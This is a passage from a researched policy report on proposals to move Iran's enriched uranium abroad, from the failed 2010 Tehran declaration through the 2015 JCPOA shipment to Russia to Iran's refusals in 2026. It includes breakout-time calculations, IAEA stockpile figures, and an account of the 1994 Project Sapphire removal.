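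Disrespect for the declaration's provisions would have been harder to verify than a missed fuel delivery, because the provisions include the fourth paragraph's clause about rhetorical statements. Read literally, that clause could have entitled Iran to take back its uranium after a hostile speech in Washington, and Turkey would apparently have had no say in whether the complaint was justified. Once the uranium was home, Iran would have been as close to a bomb as if the uranium had never left, so the protection would have lasted only until Iran asked for it back. The rule also gave the other side nothing if Iran broke its word, for instance by expelling inspectors. Iran could hardly lose its deposit by cheating, so the deposit was not a pledge in the hostage model's sense.

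The Vienna Group governments made some of these points in a paper listing nine concerns. They complained that Iran could decide on its own that others had broken the terms, and that the declaration left open what would happen to the uranium once the fuel had arrived. Tomás Rosa Bueno, a translator who reproduced the list in MR Online's *A Lesson in Bad Faith*, answered that "escrow" already means handing the deposit to whoever fulfils the conditions, and that Iran had offered the declaration only as a basis for talks. His answer is fair on the uranium's final destination, which a later agreement could easily have settled. It is weaker on Iran's right to have the uranium returned, because he treated that clause as a remedy for missed fuel deliveries when its wording is much broader.

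### How much time 1,200 kg would have bought

The declaration might have worked despite its loose drafting if the amount of uranium had still been right. The 2009 and 2010 editions of the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* each give the total that Iran had produced at Natanz by a given date. These totals were close to Iran's actual stock because it had used very little. The other figures in this table are calculated from them, assuming that 1,200 kg is enough for one bomb.

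| | 30 October 2009 | 1 May 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Low-enriched uranium produced so far | 1,763 kg | 2,427 kg |
| Left in Iran after shipping 1,200 kg | 563 kg | 1,227 kg |
| Recent production per month | about 81 kg | about 118 kg |
| Time to get back to 1,200 kg | about 8 months | none |

If Iran had shipped out 1,200 kg of its enriched uranium in October 2009, it would have been left 637 kg short of a bomb's worth. At 81 kg a month, it would have needed nearly eight months to make up the shortfall, and would then still have had to enrich the uranium to weapon grade. But the delay would have been shorter, because production sped up. Iran's total output passed 2,400 kg around 24 April 2010, so it would have had a second 1,200 kg by then even if the first had left. That date was less than six months after the end of October and less than four months after the 31 December shipping deadline.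 The first fuel would not have been due for about another eight months.

By October 2010 the IAEA had verified a total of 3,135 kg. Iran had produced 1,372 kg in the year since the proposal, and would have replaced the entire shipment while it waited for the fuel. Barzashka and Oelrich make the same point about the original deal, which never required Iran to stop enriching, and see it as a confidence-building gesture rather than a lasting restraint. Jeffrey Lewis was harsher, writing in *Zombie Fuel Swap, Back from Dead, Again* (Arms Control Wonk, 2010) that Iran could enrich uranium faster than anyone could arrange to ship it out.

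By May 2010 the same shipment would no longer have delayed a first bomb, because the 1,227 kg left behind was already enough for one. Iran had fed about 172 kg into the machines making 20 percent uranium. Subtracting all of that helps Iran's case slightly, since it leaves about 1,055 kg, but Iran would have made up the difference by early June. It had no duty to ship anything before then, because its one-month deadline would start only after a written agreement that nobody had begun to negotiate.

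The shipment would still have left Iran with enough uranium for one bomb instead of two, and at 118 kg a month Iran would have needed about ten months to get back to two. But other governments worried most about the first bomb.

By the IAEA's figures, Iran's total production of low-enriched uranium rose by about 38 percent between the end of October and the beginning of May. That contradicts Davies, who told the IAEA's board that the amount produced had nearly doubled during eight months of delay, and Lewis and others, who wrote that the stock had doubled. The amount Iran would have kept after the shipment did double, from 563 to 1,227 kg. Because that amount determined whether the deal gained any time, the American complaint was sound even though the number was wrong.

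### The objections and the sanctions vote

The other main objection was that Iran continued to enrich uranium to 20 percent. It had withdrawn only 5.7 kg by early April, but according to Barzashka and Oelrich, a stock of such material would halve the time Iran needed for a bomb. The justification for making it had also just disappeared, because Iran was about to secure two decades of reactor fuel. Salehi had said in February that Iran would stop if it got the fuel. Crail's *Brazil, Turkey Broker Fuel Swap With Iran* reports that on the day of the declaration he told Reuters that the swap and the enrichment were unrelated and that the 20 percent work would continue. This must have looked to Western governments like a reason to doubt everything else Iran had offered.

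The Vienna Group governments also objected that the uranium had no fixed departure date, because the one-month limit began only once an agreement was reached, and there was no deadline for reaching one. Davies said no country could deliver all the fuel within a year. If he was right, the Vienna Group would have missed the one-year deadline, and Iran could then have asked for its uranium back.

Brazil and Turkey replied that they had obtained what they were asked to obtain. Celso Amorim, Brazil's foreign minister, said that others had encouraged them to carry out the October proposal "without any leeway", and that nobody had told them the deal depended on ending 20 percent enrichment. American officials disputed this. They said they had raised the issue with Brazil, whose UN ambassador had asked Iran's foreign minister about it at a dinner on 7 May, and that Obama's letter was never meant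 to state the American position in full. Brazil had the better argument on the amount. Obama could have asked for more in his April letter, but he still named 1,200 kg, ten weeks after the 20 percent enrichment began. Iran's total had already reached 2,065 kg by the end of January, according to an IAEA report of February 2010.

The timing of the sanctions also hurt the plan. On 18 May, the day after the declaration, the five permanent members sent the rest of the Security Council a draft resolution on new sanctions. Hillary Clinton, the American secretary of state, said that Iran had signed only because the draft was about to become public. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, welcomed the declaration, but Russia joined the United States and France in the paper of nine concerns. They delivered it to the IAEA on 9 June, hours before the Council adopted the resolution. Brazil and Turkey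 voted against the resolution and Lebanon abstained.

Clinton was probably right about Iran's motive. But if the threat of sanctions had produced the concession, imposing them anyway taught Iran that concessions would not prevent them. This is the assurance dilemma that Pauly describes, and the critics in Washington had no easy way out of it. Lewis thought the swap had been a bad idea from the start because it did nothing about secret enrichment plants. Iran had disclosed one near Qom only the previous September. He also warned that most capitals would see the deal as a fair compromise and blame the United States for its collapse. The Arms Control Association's *Dealing With Iran's Uranium* accepted that the declaration might be a ploy but argued for pursuing it anyway, along with a halt to enrichment at 20 percent. That would have tested whether Iran wanted the fuel or only the delay, and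 would have delayed the United States by little more than a few weeks.

President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad postponed talks until at least late August as "punishment" for the sanctions, according to Crail. On 19 June Amorim announced that Brazil would give up its active role. In October, American officials suggested raising the amount Iran would send abroad to 2,000 kg, but Barzashka and Oelrich calculated that Iran by then had about 3,100 kg and would have kept 1,100 kg, still enough for a bomb. Any fixed amount would have become outdated as Iran kept enriching uranium. Negotiators needed a limit on how much Iran could keep, which they obtained in the 2015 agreement.

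## What did Iran's 2015 shipment achieve, and how was it undone?

On 28 December 2015 a ship left Iran for Russia with about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium materials, almost all of Iran's enriched stock. Iran gave up ownership of the cargo and received natural uranium in return. For the next three and a half years it kept its stock within a 300 kg limit. But in 2018 the United States left the agreement that had led to the shipment, and in 2019 it threatened sanctions against anyone who took more enriched uranium out of Iran. Iran then let its stock grow. The IAEA estimated that in June 2025 Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, whereas the material shipped in 2015 was enriched to no more than 20 percent.

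### The 300 kg limit

The shipment was one of Iran's commitments under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), which it concluded in July 2015 with the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and Germany. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the others agreed to lift their nuclear-related sanctions. The JCPOA set how much uranium could stay in Iran, whereas the earlier swap plans had set how much would leave. *Annex I*, the nuclear terms as published by the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), limited Iran to 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride enriched to 3.67 percent, or the equivalent in other chemical forms, for 15 years.

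Iran could dispose of any surplus by diluting it to the natural level or by selling it abroad in return for natural uranium. The other governments promised to help with a sale "where applicable". A sale transferred title to the buyer, so the annex had no rule for releasing the uranium, unlike the 2010 plan for a deposit in Turkey. Once the natural uranium had arrived, neither side owed the other anything for the cargo.

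The negotiators chose 300 kg because it was too little for a bomb. That weight of hexafluoride contains 202.8 kg of uranium, of which about 7.4 kg is U-235 at 3.67 percent enrichment. The IAEA treats 25 kg of U-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb, which is more than three times what Iran could keep. Albright's lower assumption for Iraq, 15 kg of weapon-grade uranium, contains about 13.5 kg of U-235, still nearly twice Iran's permitted amount. Enrichment plants also leave some U-235 behind in the waste. Allowing for such losses, Barzashka and Oelrich estimate that one crude bomb requires about 1,200 kg of low-enriched hexafluoride, four times Iran's limit.

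Capping the stockpile would not by itself slow production, so the annex also limited Iran to 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type, the IR-1, at the Natanz plant for ten years. It barred enrichment at Fordow, a second plant, for 15 years but let Iran keep up to 1,044 machines there. The surplus machines, including the more powerful IR-2m, went into a hall at Natanz, where the IAEA monitored them continuously. The deal sent the uranium abroad permanently but kept the surplus machines in Iran under seal, as the Agreed Framework had done with North Korea's fuel rods.

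The Tehran Research Reactor still needed fuel enriched to just under 20 percent. Iran had to turn its remaining oxide between 5 and 20 percent into fuel plates, send it abroad or dilute it. If Iran later failed to find a commercial supplier, the other governments would provide uranium oxide in lots of about 5 kg. They would deliver each new lot only after the IAEA had confirmed that Iran had mixed the previous one with aluminium for fuel or made it into targets for medical isotopes, which matches Schelling's advice about small instalments, applied to supply. Each lot would hold about 1 kg of U-235, so Iran would have needed at least 25 lots for a bomb.

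### Payment before delivery

The *Mikhail Dudin* carried the cargo around Europe towards St Petersburg, according to the Barents Observer's *Here comes Iran's low-enriched uranium*. *Iran ships uranium to Russia under nuclear deal* reports that an American spokesman described it as a 25,000-pound mixture of 5 and 20 percent uranium, scrap metal and unfinished fuel plates. It included all of Iran's 20 percent material except the finished fuel plates for the Tehran reactor. Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, had spoken of exporting around nine tonnes in exchange for 137 tonnes of natural uranium from Russia, according to the Belfer Center at Harvard. The American figure is higher, at about 11.3 tonnes, perhaps because it covers the full weight of the scrap and other materials.

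Kazakhstan supplied another 60 tonnes of natural uranium. Norway paid about $6 million for the uranium and its transport, and Norwegian radiation experts checked the consignment on 27 December, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Norway assists in the implementation of the agreement on Iran's nuclear programme* (2015). An Iranian spokesman put the total from both countries at 200 tonnes.

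Iran received raw uranium in exchange by the time its enriched uranium left. On 15 December its deputy foreign minister, Abbas Araqchi, said that the Russian yellowcake (uranium ore concentrate) had already arrived (Kazimov, 2015, *Iran receives yellow cake from Russia*). He expected the enriched uranium to leave once the IAEA's board had passed a resolution on Iran's past weapons-related work, and the board passed it that day. The last Kazakh batch arrived by the day the ship sailed. Iran avoided the year-long wait that had defeated the 2009 deal largely because it accepted raw uranium, which suppliers could deliver at once.

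Salehi described three choices for the surplus, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Turning it into fuel would take two or three years, diluting it would be "an irrational thing to do" after all the effort of enriching it, and exchanging it was easier. His organisation's spokesman called the trade very good and valuable. Counting only U-235, Iran did gain from it. If the nine tonnes had an average enrichment of 4 percent, they held about 360 kg of U-235. The 197 tonnes of yellowcake, which is about 85 percent uranium, held nearly 1,200 kg, over three times as much. But Iran gave up years of enrichment work. At its pace in the spring of 2010, 118 kg a month, it would have needed more than six years to produce nine tonnes again.

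Iran gained far more from the lifting of sanctions than the cargo was worth on the market. The Russian newspaper Izvestiya guessed that the cargo was worth at least $50 million. The 197 tonnes of natural uranium Iran received in exchange would come to about $20 million at the price Norway paid, including transport, so Iran may have sold cheaply, but it had few other customers. Stephen Mull, the American official in charge of carrying out the deal, told Congress that lifting sanctions gave Iran the use of about $50 billion of its frozen assets, a thousand times Izvestiya's estimate (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Iran Nuclear Deal Oversight*, 2016).

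### What the inspectors could confirm

On 16 January 2016 the IAEA confirmed in *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016) that Iran had no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium left. Iran had also dealt with all its uranium oxide enriched to between 5 and 20 percent by one of the permitted routes, and had irradiated every fuel plate it had made for the Tehran reactor. The United States, the European Union and the Security Council lifted their nuclear-related sanctions the same day, 19 days after the ship sailed. Iran carried the risk during those 19 days because it had sent away its main bargaining chip before getting relief.

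The agency certified the uranium that remained in Iran, but its quarterly reports don't give the quantities exported, as the Belfer Center notes. The remaining uranium is the right thing to measure for estimating breakout time, because uranium in Russia cannot shorten Iran's path to a bomb. To look for undeclared uranium in Iran, the agency relied on the deal's other provisions, which let it follow uranium from the ore mills onward for 25 years and track key centrifuge parts for 20. Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access than ordinary safeguards do.

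Nobody outside Russia had comparable information about the cargo. In February 2016 Mull told Congress that the United States did not know its precise location and called this a Russian custody issue, according to an Associated Press report in the Times of Israel. A source at Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, had told Izvestiya that various civilian sites would use the uranium and that the company would not name them, to protect them from terrorists. This lack of information, which critics treated as a weakness, made little difference to Iran's breakout time. Russia did not need Iranian uranium for its own weapons, so the danger was that it might send the material back, and ships carrying tonnes of enriched uranium would have been hard to hide from the many inspectors in Iran.

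Even opponents of the deal accepted that the shipment had worked. Eliot Engel, the committee's senior Democrat, had voted against the deal but said at the same hearing that Iran "no longer has enough fuel to make a nuclear weapon". The chairman, Edward Royce, focused on the money and on what would happen when the limits expired.

### How much of the year came from the shipment

John Kerry, the American secretary of state, said that the shipment alone had raised Iran's breakout time from two or three months to nine "overnight", and that the figure would exceed a year once Iran had finished its remaining tasks. His remarks are in *Progress on Enacting Nuclear Deal*, a page of the United States Institute of Peace (USIP, 2015), a research body that Congress funds. By his figures, the shipment added six or seven months of a total gain of nine or ten, or about two thirds.

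That split probably gives the shipment too much credit. On 17 December, 11 days before the ship left, Mull (2015) told the Senate that Iran had already removed more than 5,000 centrifuges, so Kerry's nine months may partly reflect their removal. A simple model also shows why no single split can be correct. Suppose that enriching natural uranium into one bomb's worth of weapon-grade material takes 100 units of work, 70 of which are already done if Iran starts with enough low-enriched uranium. Mull told the House committee that Iran had dismantled two thirds of its installed capacity. The deal left it with about 6,000 machines, so it must have started with about 18,000. Suppose also that the full set does 24 units of work a month and the reduced set 8.

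| | 18,000 machines | 6,000 machines |
|---|---|---|
| Enriched stock still in Iran | 1.3 months | 3.8 months |
| Enriched stock shipped abroad | 4.2 months | 12.5 months |

In this model, shipping the uranium adds about three months to the breakout time if Iran keeps all its machines, and removing the machines adds two and a half if it keeps its uranium. Doing both adds more than 11 months. Whichever step comes second seems to achieve more, because each multiplies the effect of the other. The model ignores the 300 kg that Iran kept. It also ignores the time Iran would have needed to rearrange its machines for weapon-grade production, which is one reason its starting figure is below the official two or three months. But it matches Kerry's statement that the shipment had more than tripled the breakout time, and it explains why the deal needed both measures to reach a year.

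Critics argued that Iran could get a bomb's worth of enriched uranium much sooner. In 2015 Albright told a Senate committee that it might need only six or seven months, according to The Tower, an advocacy outlet. The deal did not require Iran to dismantle its equipment fully, and he thought Iran would probably reinstall its stored IR-2m centrifuges. Senator Robert Menendez doubted that six or seven months would give a president enough time to respond. *Iran's Short Breakout Time Under JCPOA 2.0* (2022), from JINSA, a Washington group critical of the deal, estimated 4.8 to 6.5 months if governments revived the deal and Iran could again store its advanced centrifuges. By May 2025, Iran International reported, Albright put the figure at 4.5 months even with the old limits back in force, because Iran had over 13,000 advanced centrifuges and more experience. He gave about 12 months for the original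 deal, presumably without assuming that Iran would reinstall its stored centrifuges.

These disagreements are almost entirely about the centrifuges. The low estimates all depend on machines that Iran had stored or later built, and none depends on the uranium returning from Russia. The Arms Control Association notes in *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* that supporters presented the 12 months as time for other governments to respond, while critics complained that the deal secured "only" 12 months, and only for its first decade. Both sides were considering a scenario in which Iran would expel the inspectors and enrich as fast as it could. Iran never tried this while the deal lasted, so the estimates remain untested.

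### Surplus uranium and heavy water

Iran kept enriching after the shipment, so it had to keep disposing of the surplus. The world already had more enriched uranium than it needed, and the Belfer Center reported that Iran had difficulty finding another buyer. An accounting change in February 2017 helped by cutting Iran's official stock in half. Large amounts of uranium stuck in pipes were reclassified as unrecoverable but not moved, according to a Reuters report in the Jordan Times, *Iran plans to buy Kazakh uranium ore* (2017).

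Iran also received natural uranium, which the deal did not limit. Tasnim News Agency's *Iran Receives Yellowcake, Enriched Uranium from Russia* (2017) reported a delivery of 149 tonnes, which raised Iran's stock to 360 tonnes. An Iranian official quoted by Tasnim said the delivery was three times what Iran had produced at home in 12 or 13 years. The Middle East Institute, a Washington research centre, considered such imports a loophole. They mattered little while Iran had only 5,060 slow centrifuges, but they left it well supplied if it installed more.

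The deal also limited Iran's stock of heavy water, which allows a reactor to run on natural uranium. Such reactors produce plutonium, and Iran's unfinished one at Arak would have made enough for about two bombs a year. The deal therefore required Iran to fill the reactor's core vessel with concrete and redesign the plant. Iran could keep 130 tonnes of heavy water until the new reactor was running and 90 tonnes afterwards, and had to offer any excess for sale abroad. Its heavy-water plant kept producing more. In February 2016 Iran shipped out 20 tonnes under IAEA seal, which brought its stock below the limit, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA issues first Iran verification report*. It sold some to the United States, the Iran Times (2019) reported.

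Heavy water that had no buyer went to Oman, where Iran stored it while it looked for one. According to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2019), a Washington group that opposed the deal, Iran could sell the water to foreign buyers from there. This was the nearest the JCPOA came in practice to a deposit with a third country. The agreement had no provision for such a deposit, and its annex refers to delivery to an international buyer. The governments had not agreed on who could order the water's return or what would happen if nobody bought it. When Iran exceeded the limit in 2016, the other parties made clear that they had no duty to arrange a sale.

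### How the United States closed the route

The United States withdrew from the deal in May 2018 and reimposed its sanctions. Many of these were secondary sanctions, which penalise foreign companies for dealing with Iran outside American territory. A Russian company that took Iranian uranium could lose business with the United States. In November 2018, when nuclear sanctions came back into force, the State Department issued 180-day waivers that let foreign partners continue some of the deal's nuclear projects, including the uranium exchange and the storage in Oman.

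On 3 May 2019 the administration let those two waivers lapse. In *Advancing the Maximum Pressure Campaign by Restricting Iran's Nuclear Activities* (2019), the State Department warned that anyone involved in moving enriched uranium out of Iran in exchange for natural uranium would risk sanctions. The department would also no longer permit storage of Iran's excess heavy water, which "must not be made available to Iran in any fashion". It renewed other waivers for 90 days, including those for fuel deliveries to the Tehran reactor and the removal of spent fuel. According to an Associated Press report in the Washington Times (2019), the administration wanted to force Iran to stop enriching.

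The instruction meant that Oman could neither keep Iran's heavy water nor return it. The United States, which had left the agreement, was putting pressure on a custodian that had no part in the dispute. Iran could lose control of its heavy water even though it had not yet broken any of the deal's limits on uranium.

The Arms Control Association's *Understanding the U.S. Moves on JCPOA Nonproliferation Project Waivers* called the decision an apparent attempt to provoke Iran into breaking the deal without putting the other parties in breach. It argued that this was possible because the agreement did not require uranium sales or storage abroad. The State Department insisted that Iran "must be strictly held to current nuclear limits" while closing the easiest way to meet them.

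But Iran could still have stayed under the limit lawfully, by diluting the surplus at home or by pausing enrichment. It chose to exceed the limit mainly because it was losing oil revenue. On 8 May it announced that it would no longer respect the limits on uranium and heavy water, and threatened to go further unless the remaining parties helped it get around American sanctions, especially on its oil sales, according to the AFP report carried by SpaceWar. Losing the exchange gave Iran a good argument, that Washington had blocked exports the deal provided for. Even so, keeping the two waivers would probably not have kept Iran under the limit once its oil revenue had collapsed.

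On 1 July 2019 the IAEA (2019) measured 205.0 kg of uranium against the permitted 202.8, an excess of about 1 percent. A week later, the agency's instruments at Natanz showed Iran enriching above 3.67 percent, and Iran told the IAEA that the level was about 4.5 percent. Monitoring had detected both breaches, but the United States had already used its main penalty, reimposing sanctions, while Iran was within the limits. In terms of the hostage model, Iran had lost much of its sanctions relief without cheating, so the threat of losing it could no longer deter Iran.

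### From 205 kg to 440.9 kg at 60 percent

Iran rebuilt its stock in the open. The IAEA reported 1,020 kg of uranium in March 2020 and 1,571 kg in June, all enriched below 5 percent, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Continues to Stockpile Uranium*. The 1,200 kg of hexafluoride that Barzashka and Oelrich give as enough for one bomb contains about 811 kg of uranium. Iran therefore had enough low-enriched material for one bomb within about eight months of passing the limit, and nearly enough for two by June. It was again using the stock to bargain. Its ambassador to the IAEA told the agency's board that month that Iran was ready to "reverse all remedial actions", its name for its breaches.

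Enriching uranium to 60 percent takes almost all the work needed to reach weapon grade. The 11 tonnes that Iran shipped to Russia had mostly been below 5 percent. In 2022, Iran had 43.1 kg at 60 percent, which the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iranian Breakout Timeline Now at Zero* noted was slightly more than the IAEA's threshold for one bomb. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg at 60 percent on 13 June 2025, the day Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites. That was more than ten times the threshold.

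The 197 tonnes of natural uranium that Iran received for the 2015 cargo would have been more than enough to produce the 440.9 kg, though no public record shows which uranium Iran used. The 440.9 kg contains about 265 kg of U-235, and an enrichment plant would need roughly 60 to 90 tonnes of natural uranium to produce it, allowing for ordinary losses.

### What Iran could not get back

When the United States withdrew in 2018, Iran had no claim on the uranium in Russia. Russia had bought it and, by its own account, intended to use it at several civilian sites. An official of Iran's atomic energy organisation had said in early 2017 that the 20 percent material would "remain secure with Russia" and come back as Iran needed it. In practice this meant 5 kg shipments for a research reactor, under IAEA supervision, and Iran received one in February 2017. The renewed American sanctions did not entitle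 Iran to the rest. Iran also lost the enrichment work that had gone into the low-enriched part of the cargo, and had to repeat that work on new uranium.

Iran still had natural uranium, scientists and centrifuges. The centrifuges were stored at Natanz, the plant where Iran would need them. Iran could replace the uranium it had shipped out only because it had those machines and the thousands of better ones it built later. Albright concluded in 2025 that any new limits should require Iran to destroy its centrifuges and related equipment instead of storing them.

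For the other governments, the most durable part of the deal was that Iran had no right to take its uranium back. Had Russia held the cargo on the terms of the 2010 Turkish plan, Iran could have demanded the return of about nine tonnes of enriched uranium in May 2018, days after the American withdrawal, and Russia would have had a legal reason to send it. Instead, Iran did not accumulate one bomb's worth of low-enriched uranium again until about March 2020, nearly two years after the withdrawal. Iran could not reclaim the material it had given up, while the United States had needed only a presidential decision to withdraw its own concessions.

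## Why does Iran refuse to send its uranium abroad in 2026?

Iran's leaders seem to have concluded that giving up their enriched uranium would not protect them from another attack. In June 2025, days after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites, Iran offered to send its most highly enriched uranium abroad in exchange for yellowcake. The United States and Israel later attacked Iran again during negotiations, and President Trump abandoned a new memorandum three weeks after signing it. By November 2026 the head of Iran's security council was refusing to let any of the uranium leave. The United States wants it out of the country partly because inspectors have not seen it since June 2025. Iran has said it might dilute the uranium at home instead, which would delay a bomb by about three weeks to a year, depending on how much Iran diluted it.

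### How the inspectors lost track of the stock

The IAEA could account for Iran's declared uranium until 13 June 2025, when Israel began bombing. The United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June, and the attacks ended two days later. *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت*, the Persian text of the agency's 13 November 2026 report on the Iranian news site Tabnak, describes what followed. The agency stopped its checks when the bombing began and withdrew all its inspectors at the end of June. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. In September 2025 Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume, but Iran declared the agreement void on 20 November, the day the agency's board demanded regular reports on the stockpile.

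Besides its 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, Iran had around 200 kg enriched to 20 percent before the bombing, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's head, says that 18 containers entered a tunnel at the Isfahan nuclear complex on 9 June 2025, four days before the war, probably carrying about 200 kg of the 60 percent material (Kasraie and Janjevic, 2026, *What will happen to Iran's nuclear material?*). He thinks most of the surviving stock is still at Isfahan and some is at Natanz, but nobody has checked. Satellite images from February 2026 showed vehicles moving regularly around the tunnel entrances. Iran turned down the IAEA's request to look inside.

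In November 2026 the agency wrote that it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The agency lacked the information to rule out diversion, which is not evidence that Iran has diverted anything. It was also "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025 and has never let the agency inspect, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

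### Offers and refusals

Amir Saeid Iravani, Iran's ambassador to the United Nations, made the clearest official offer on 28 June 2025. Iran International's *Iran says open to transferring highly enriched uranium abroad* (2025) reports that he said in a written interview that Iran was prepared to send its 60 and 20 percent uranium to another country in return for yellowcake, much as it had in 2015. Iranian officials had loudly rejected the idea before the war. Oman Observer's *Iran signals openness to transfers of enriched uranium abroad* (2025) adds that he suggested keeping the uranium in Iran under IAEA supervision, but refused to give up Iran's right to produce its own uranium.

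American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks in Geneva in February 2026, with Grossi there to advise on verification. Before war resumed later that month, Iran had signalled that it would ship out half of its uranium enriched to 60 percent, according to *Iran's Supreme Leader says enriched uranium must stay in country* (Hafezi and Ayyub, 2026), which does not name the official who gave the signal. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again and killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired at Gulf states that host American bases and effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes. The United States blockaded Iranian ports. A ceasefire began on 7 April.

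In April Trump announced that Iran had agreed to hand its stockpile to the United States, and Iran denied it within hours. On 10 May *Iran Makes New Offer on Uranium in Response to US, WSJ Says* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) relayed a report that Iran had offered to send part of the stockpile to a third country but would not dismantle its nuclear facilities. On 21 May two Iranian sources cited by Hafezi and Ayyub said that the new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, had ordered the uranium to stay in Iran. *Trump says not to rush as U.S. nears potential Iran deal* (Magdy, Lidman and Superville, 2026) later quoted an official with knowledge of the talks who expected Iran to dilute some of the uranium and send the rest abroad.

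These reports may all be accurate, because Iran's negotiators could have suggested an idea that its leader then forbade. But every report since the February attack that Iran would export its uranium relies on unnamed sources or on Trump, and the Iranian officials who spoke on the record ruled it out. Ebrahim Azizi, who heads the security committee of Iran's parliament, ruled it out on 29 May, according to Parapolitika, a Greek news site. A week later, an unnamed source close to the negotiators denied that Iran had agreed even to a partial transfer, according to Iran International's *Iran denies report it agreed to transfer enriched uranium stockpile* (2026).

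On 17 June Trump and President Masoud Pezeshkian signed a memorandum declaring the war over. Axios' *Full text of U.S.-Iran memorandum of understanding* (2026) gives the wording an American official read to reporters. The United States would lift its blockade within 30 days and let Iran sell oil at once, Iran would reopen the strait, and the two would negotiate a final deal within 60 days. They would also agree how to deal with the enriched uranium, with "down-blending on site under the supervision of the IAEA" as the minimum. Because this was only a minimum, the Americans could still ask for export, but Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, said the material would not go abroad and that dilution was the current option, according to Annahar's *Trump Signs Memorandum of Understanding with Iran*. The memorandum gave no quantity, target level or timetable for the dilution, as Outlook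 India points out.

The two sides soon exchanged strikes again. On 8 July Trump declared the memorandum over. On 19 July an Iranian deputy foreign minister said the United States had stopped honouring all its commitments and that Iran was responding in kind. The 60 days ran out in mid-August without a deal. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years.

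Mohsen Rezaei, who became secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council in August, has since repeated the refusal several times. On 20 October he said that not even a particle of the uranium would leave Iran, though he did not rule out diluting it. *Transfer of highly enriched uranium not on Iran’s agenda* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, reported the foreign ministry's refusal on 9 November. Two days later, RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026) quoted Rezaei as saying Iran had told Moscow of its decision.

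| Date | Position on the uranium | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 28 June 2025 | Export the 60 and 20 percent stock for yellowcake, or keep it in Iran under supervision | Official: Iran's UN ambassador |
| Before 28 February 2026 | Export half of the 60 percent stock | Reuters report, speaker not named |
| April 2026 | Hand the stock to the United States | Trump's claim, which Iran denied |
| 10 May 2026 | Export part to a third country | Press report, which Iran did not confirm |
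| 21 May 2026 | Export nothing; perhaps dilute | Two unnamed senior Iranians |
| 24 May 2026 | Dilute some and export the rest | Unnamed regional officials |
| 17 June 2026 | Dilute in Iran, as a minimum | Official: signed memorandum |
| October–November 2026 | Export nothing | Official: Rezaei and the foreign ministry |

In late November Mojtaba Ferdousipour, Iran's senior diplomat in Cairo, said that Tehran was seriously studying a smaller deal proposed by Qatar and Pakistan, according to 1news.az's *Iran will keep enriched uranium on its territory*. Under the proposal, Iran could enrich uranium to 3.67 percent, the limit in the 2015 deal, and would get some sanctions relief and some of its frozen money, but its existing stock would stay in Iran. On 1 December Trump told reporters, "We don't think we need an agreement any longer" (National Herald, *Trump says US no longer seeks agreement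 with Iran amid rising tensions*). Rezaei replied on 4 December that the Strait of Hormuz would stay closed until the United States met seven Iranian conditions, according to *Iran Will Not Make Concessions to US on Opening Strait of Hormuz* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet.

### How to move uranium out of a bombed tunnel

The United States has removed more bomb material from a foreign country than Iran now holds. In 1994, in Project Sapphire, it took 600 kg of uranium enriched to 90 percent from a plant in Kazakhstan, which had inherited the material from the Soviet Union. That uranium contained about 540 kg of U-235, twice as much as Iran's 60 percent stock. An American team spent more than a month repacking it into over 440 special containers. Two C-5 transport planes then flew it to Delaware, refuelling in the air three times to avoid stopping at a foreign airfield. Unmarked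 trucks took it to Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and the Americans eventually diluted it into fuel for power reactors.

After Sapphire and similar operations, the US Energy Department set up a mobile packaging programme that can send specialists abroad with X-ray machines, scales and sealed boxes for handling dangerous material. At Isfahan, the specialists would first need heavy machinery to dig out the entrances, which Iran reinforced before the 2026 war. Recent strikes buried the entrances at Natanz even deeper.

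The uranium is stored as hexafluoride in cylinders that Scientific American's *Trump wants Iran’s ‘nuclear dust’* compares to large scuba tanks. The cylinders may still be inside protective outer containers, which also keep them far enough apart to prevent an accidental chain reaction. If so, they are probably safe to handle. If a cylinder has cracked, its contents react with moisture in the air to form hydrogen fluoride, which can kill anyone who breathes it. Remotely operated robots could look for damage before people went in. A team would then weigh each cylinder and check the enrichment with X-rays, while IAEA experts confirmed the results. The team would have to decide whether the material could travel as it was or had to be converted to oxide powder. After that, it could repack the uranium and load it onto a plane, train or ship.

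Scott Roecker, who used to run the Energy Department's office for removing nuclear material, told the Wall Street Journal that removing the uranium would take weeks. He told Scientific American that he had never seen anyone remove highly enriched uranium from a country that did not cooperate. Without Iran's cooperation, soldiers would have to hold the site throughout the digging and packing. When the Americans removed uranium from Kazakhstan, the plant was undamaged and the government cooperated.

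Iran could also say that bombs had destroyed some of the uranium, as it suggested in 2025. One bomb takes about 42 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, so Iran could hand over more than 90 percent of its stock and keep enough for a weapon. David Albright, a former inspector, says that environmental samples should reveal traces of uranium wherever a container burst. Inspectors would need the right to question staff and to take samples at every site where Iran claimed a loss.

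### Russia, Kazakhstan or the United States

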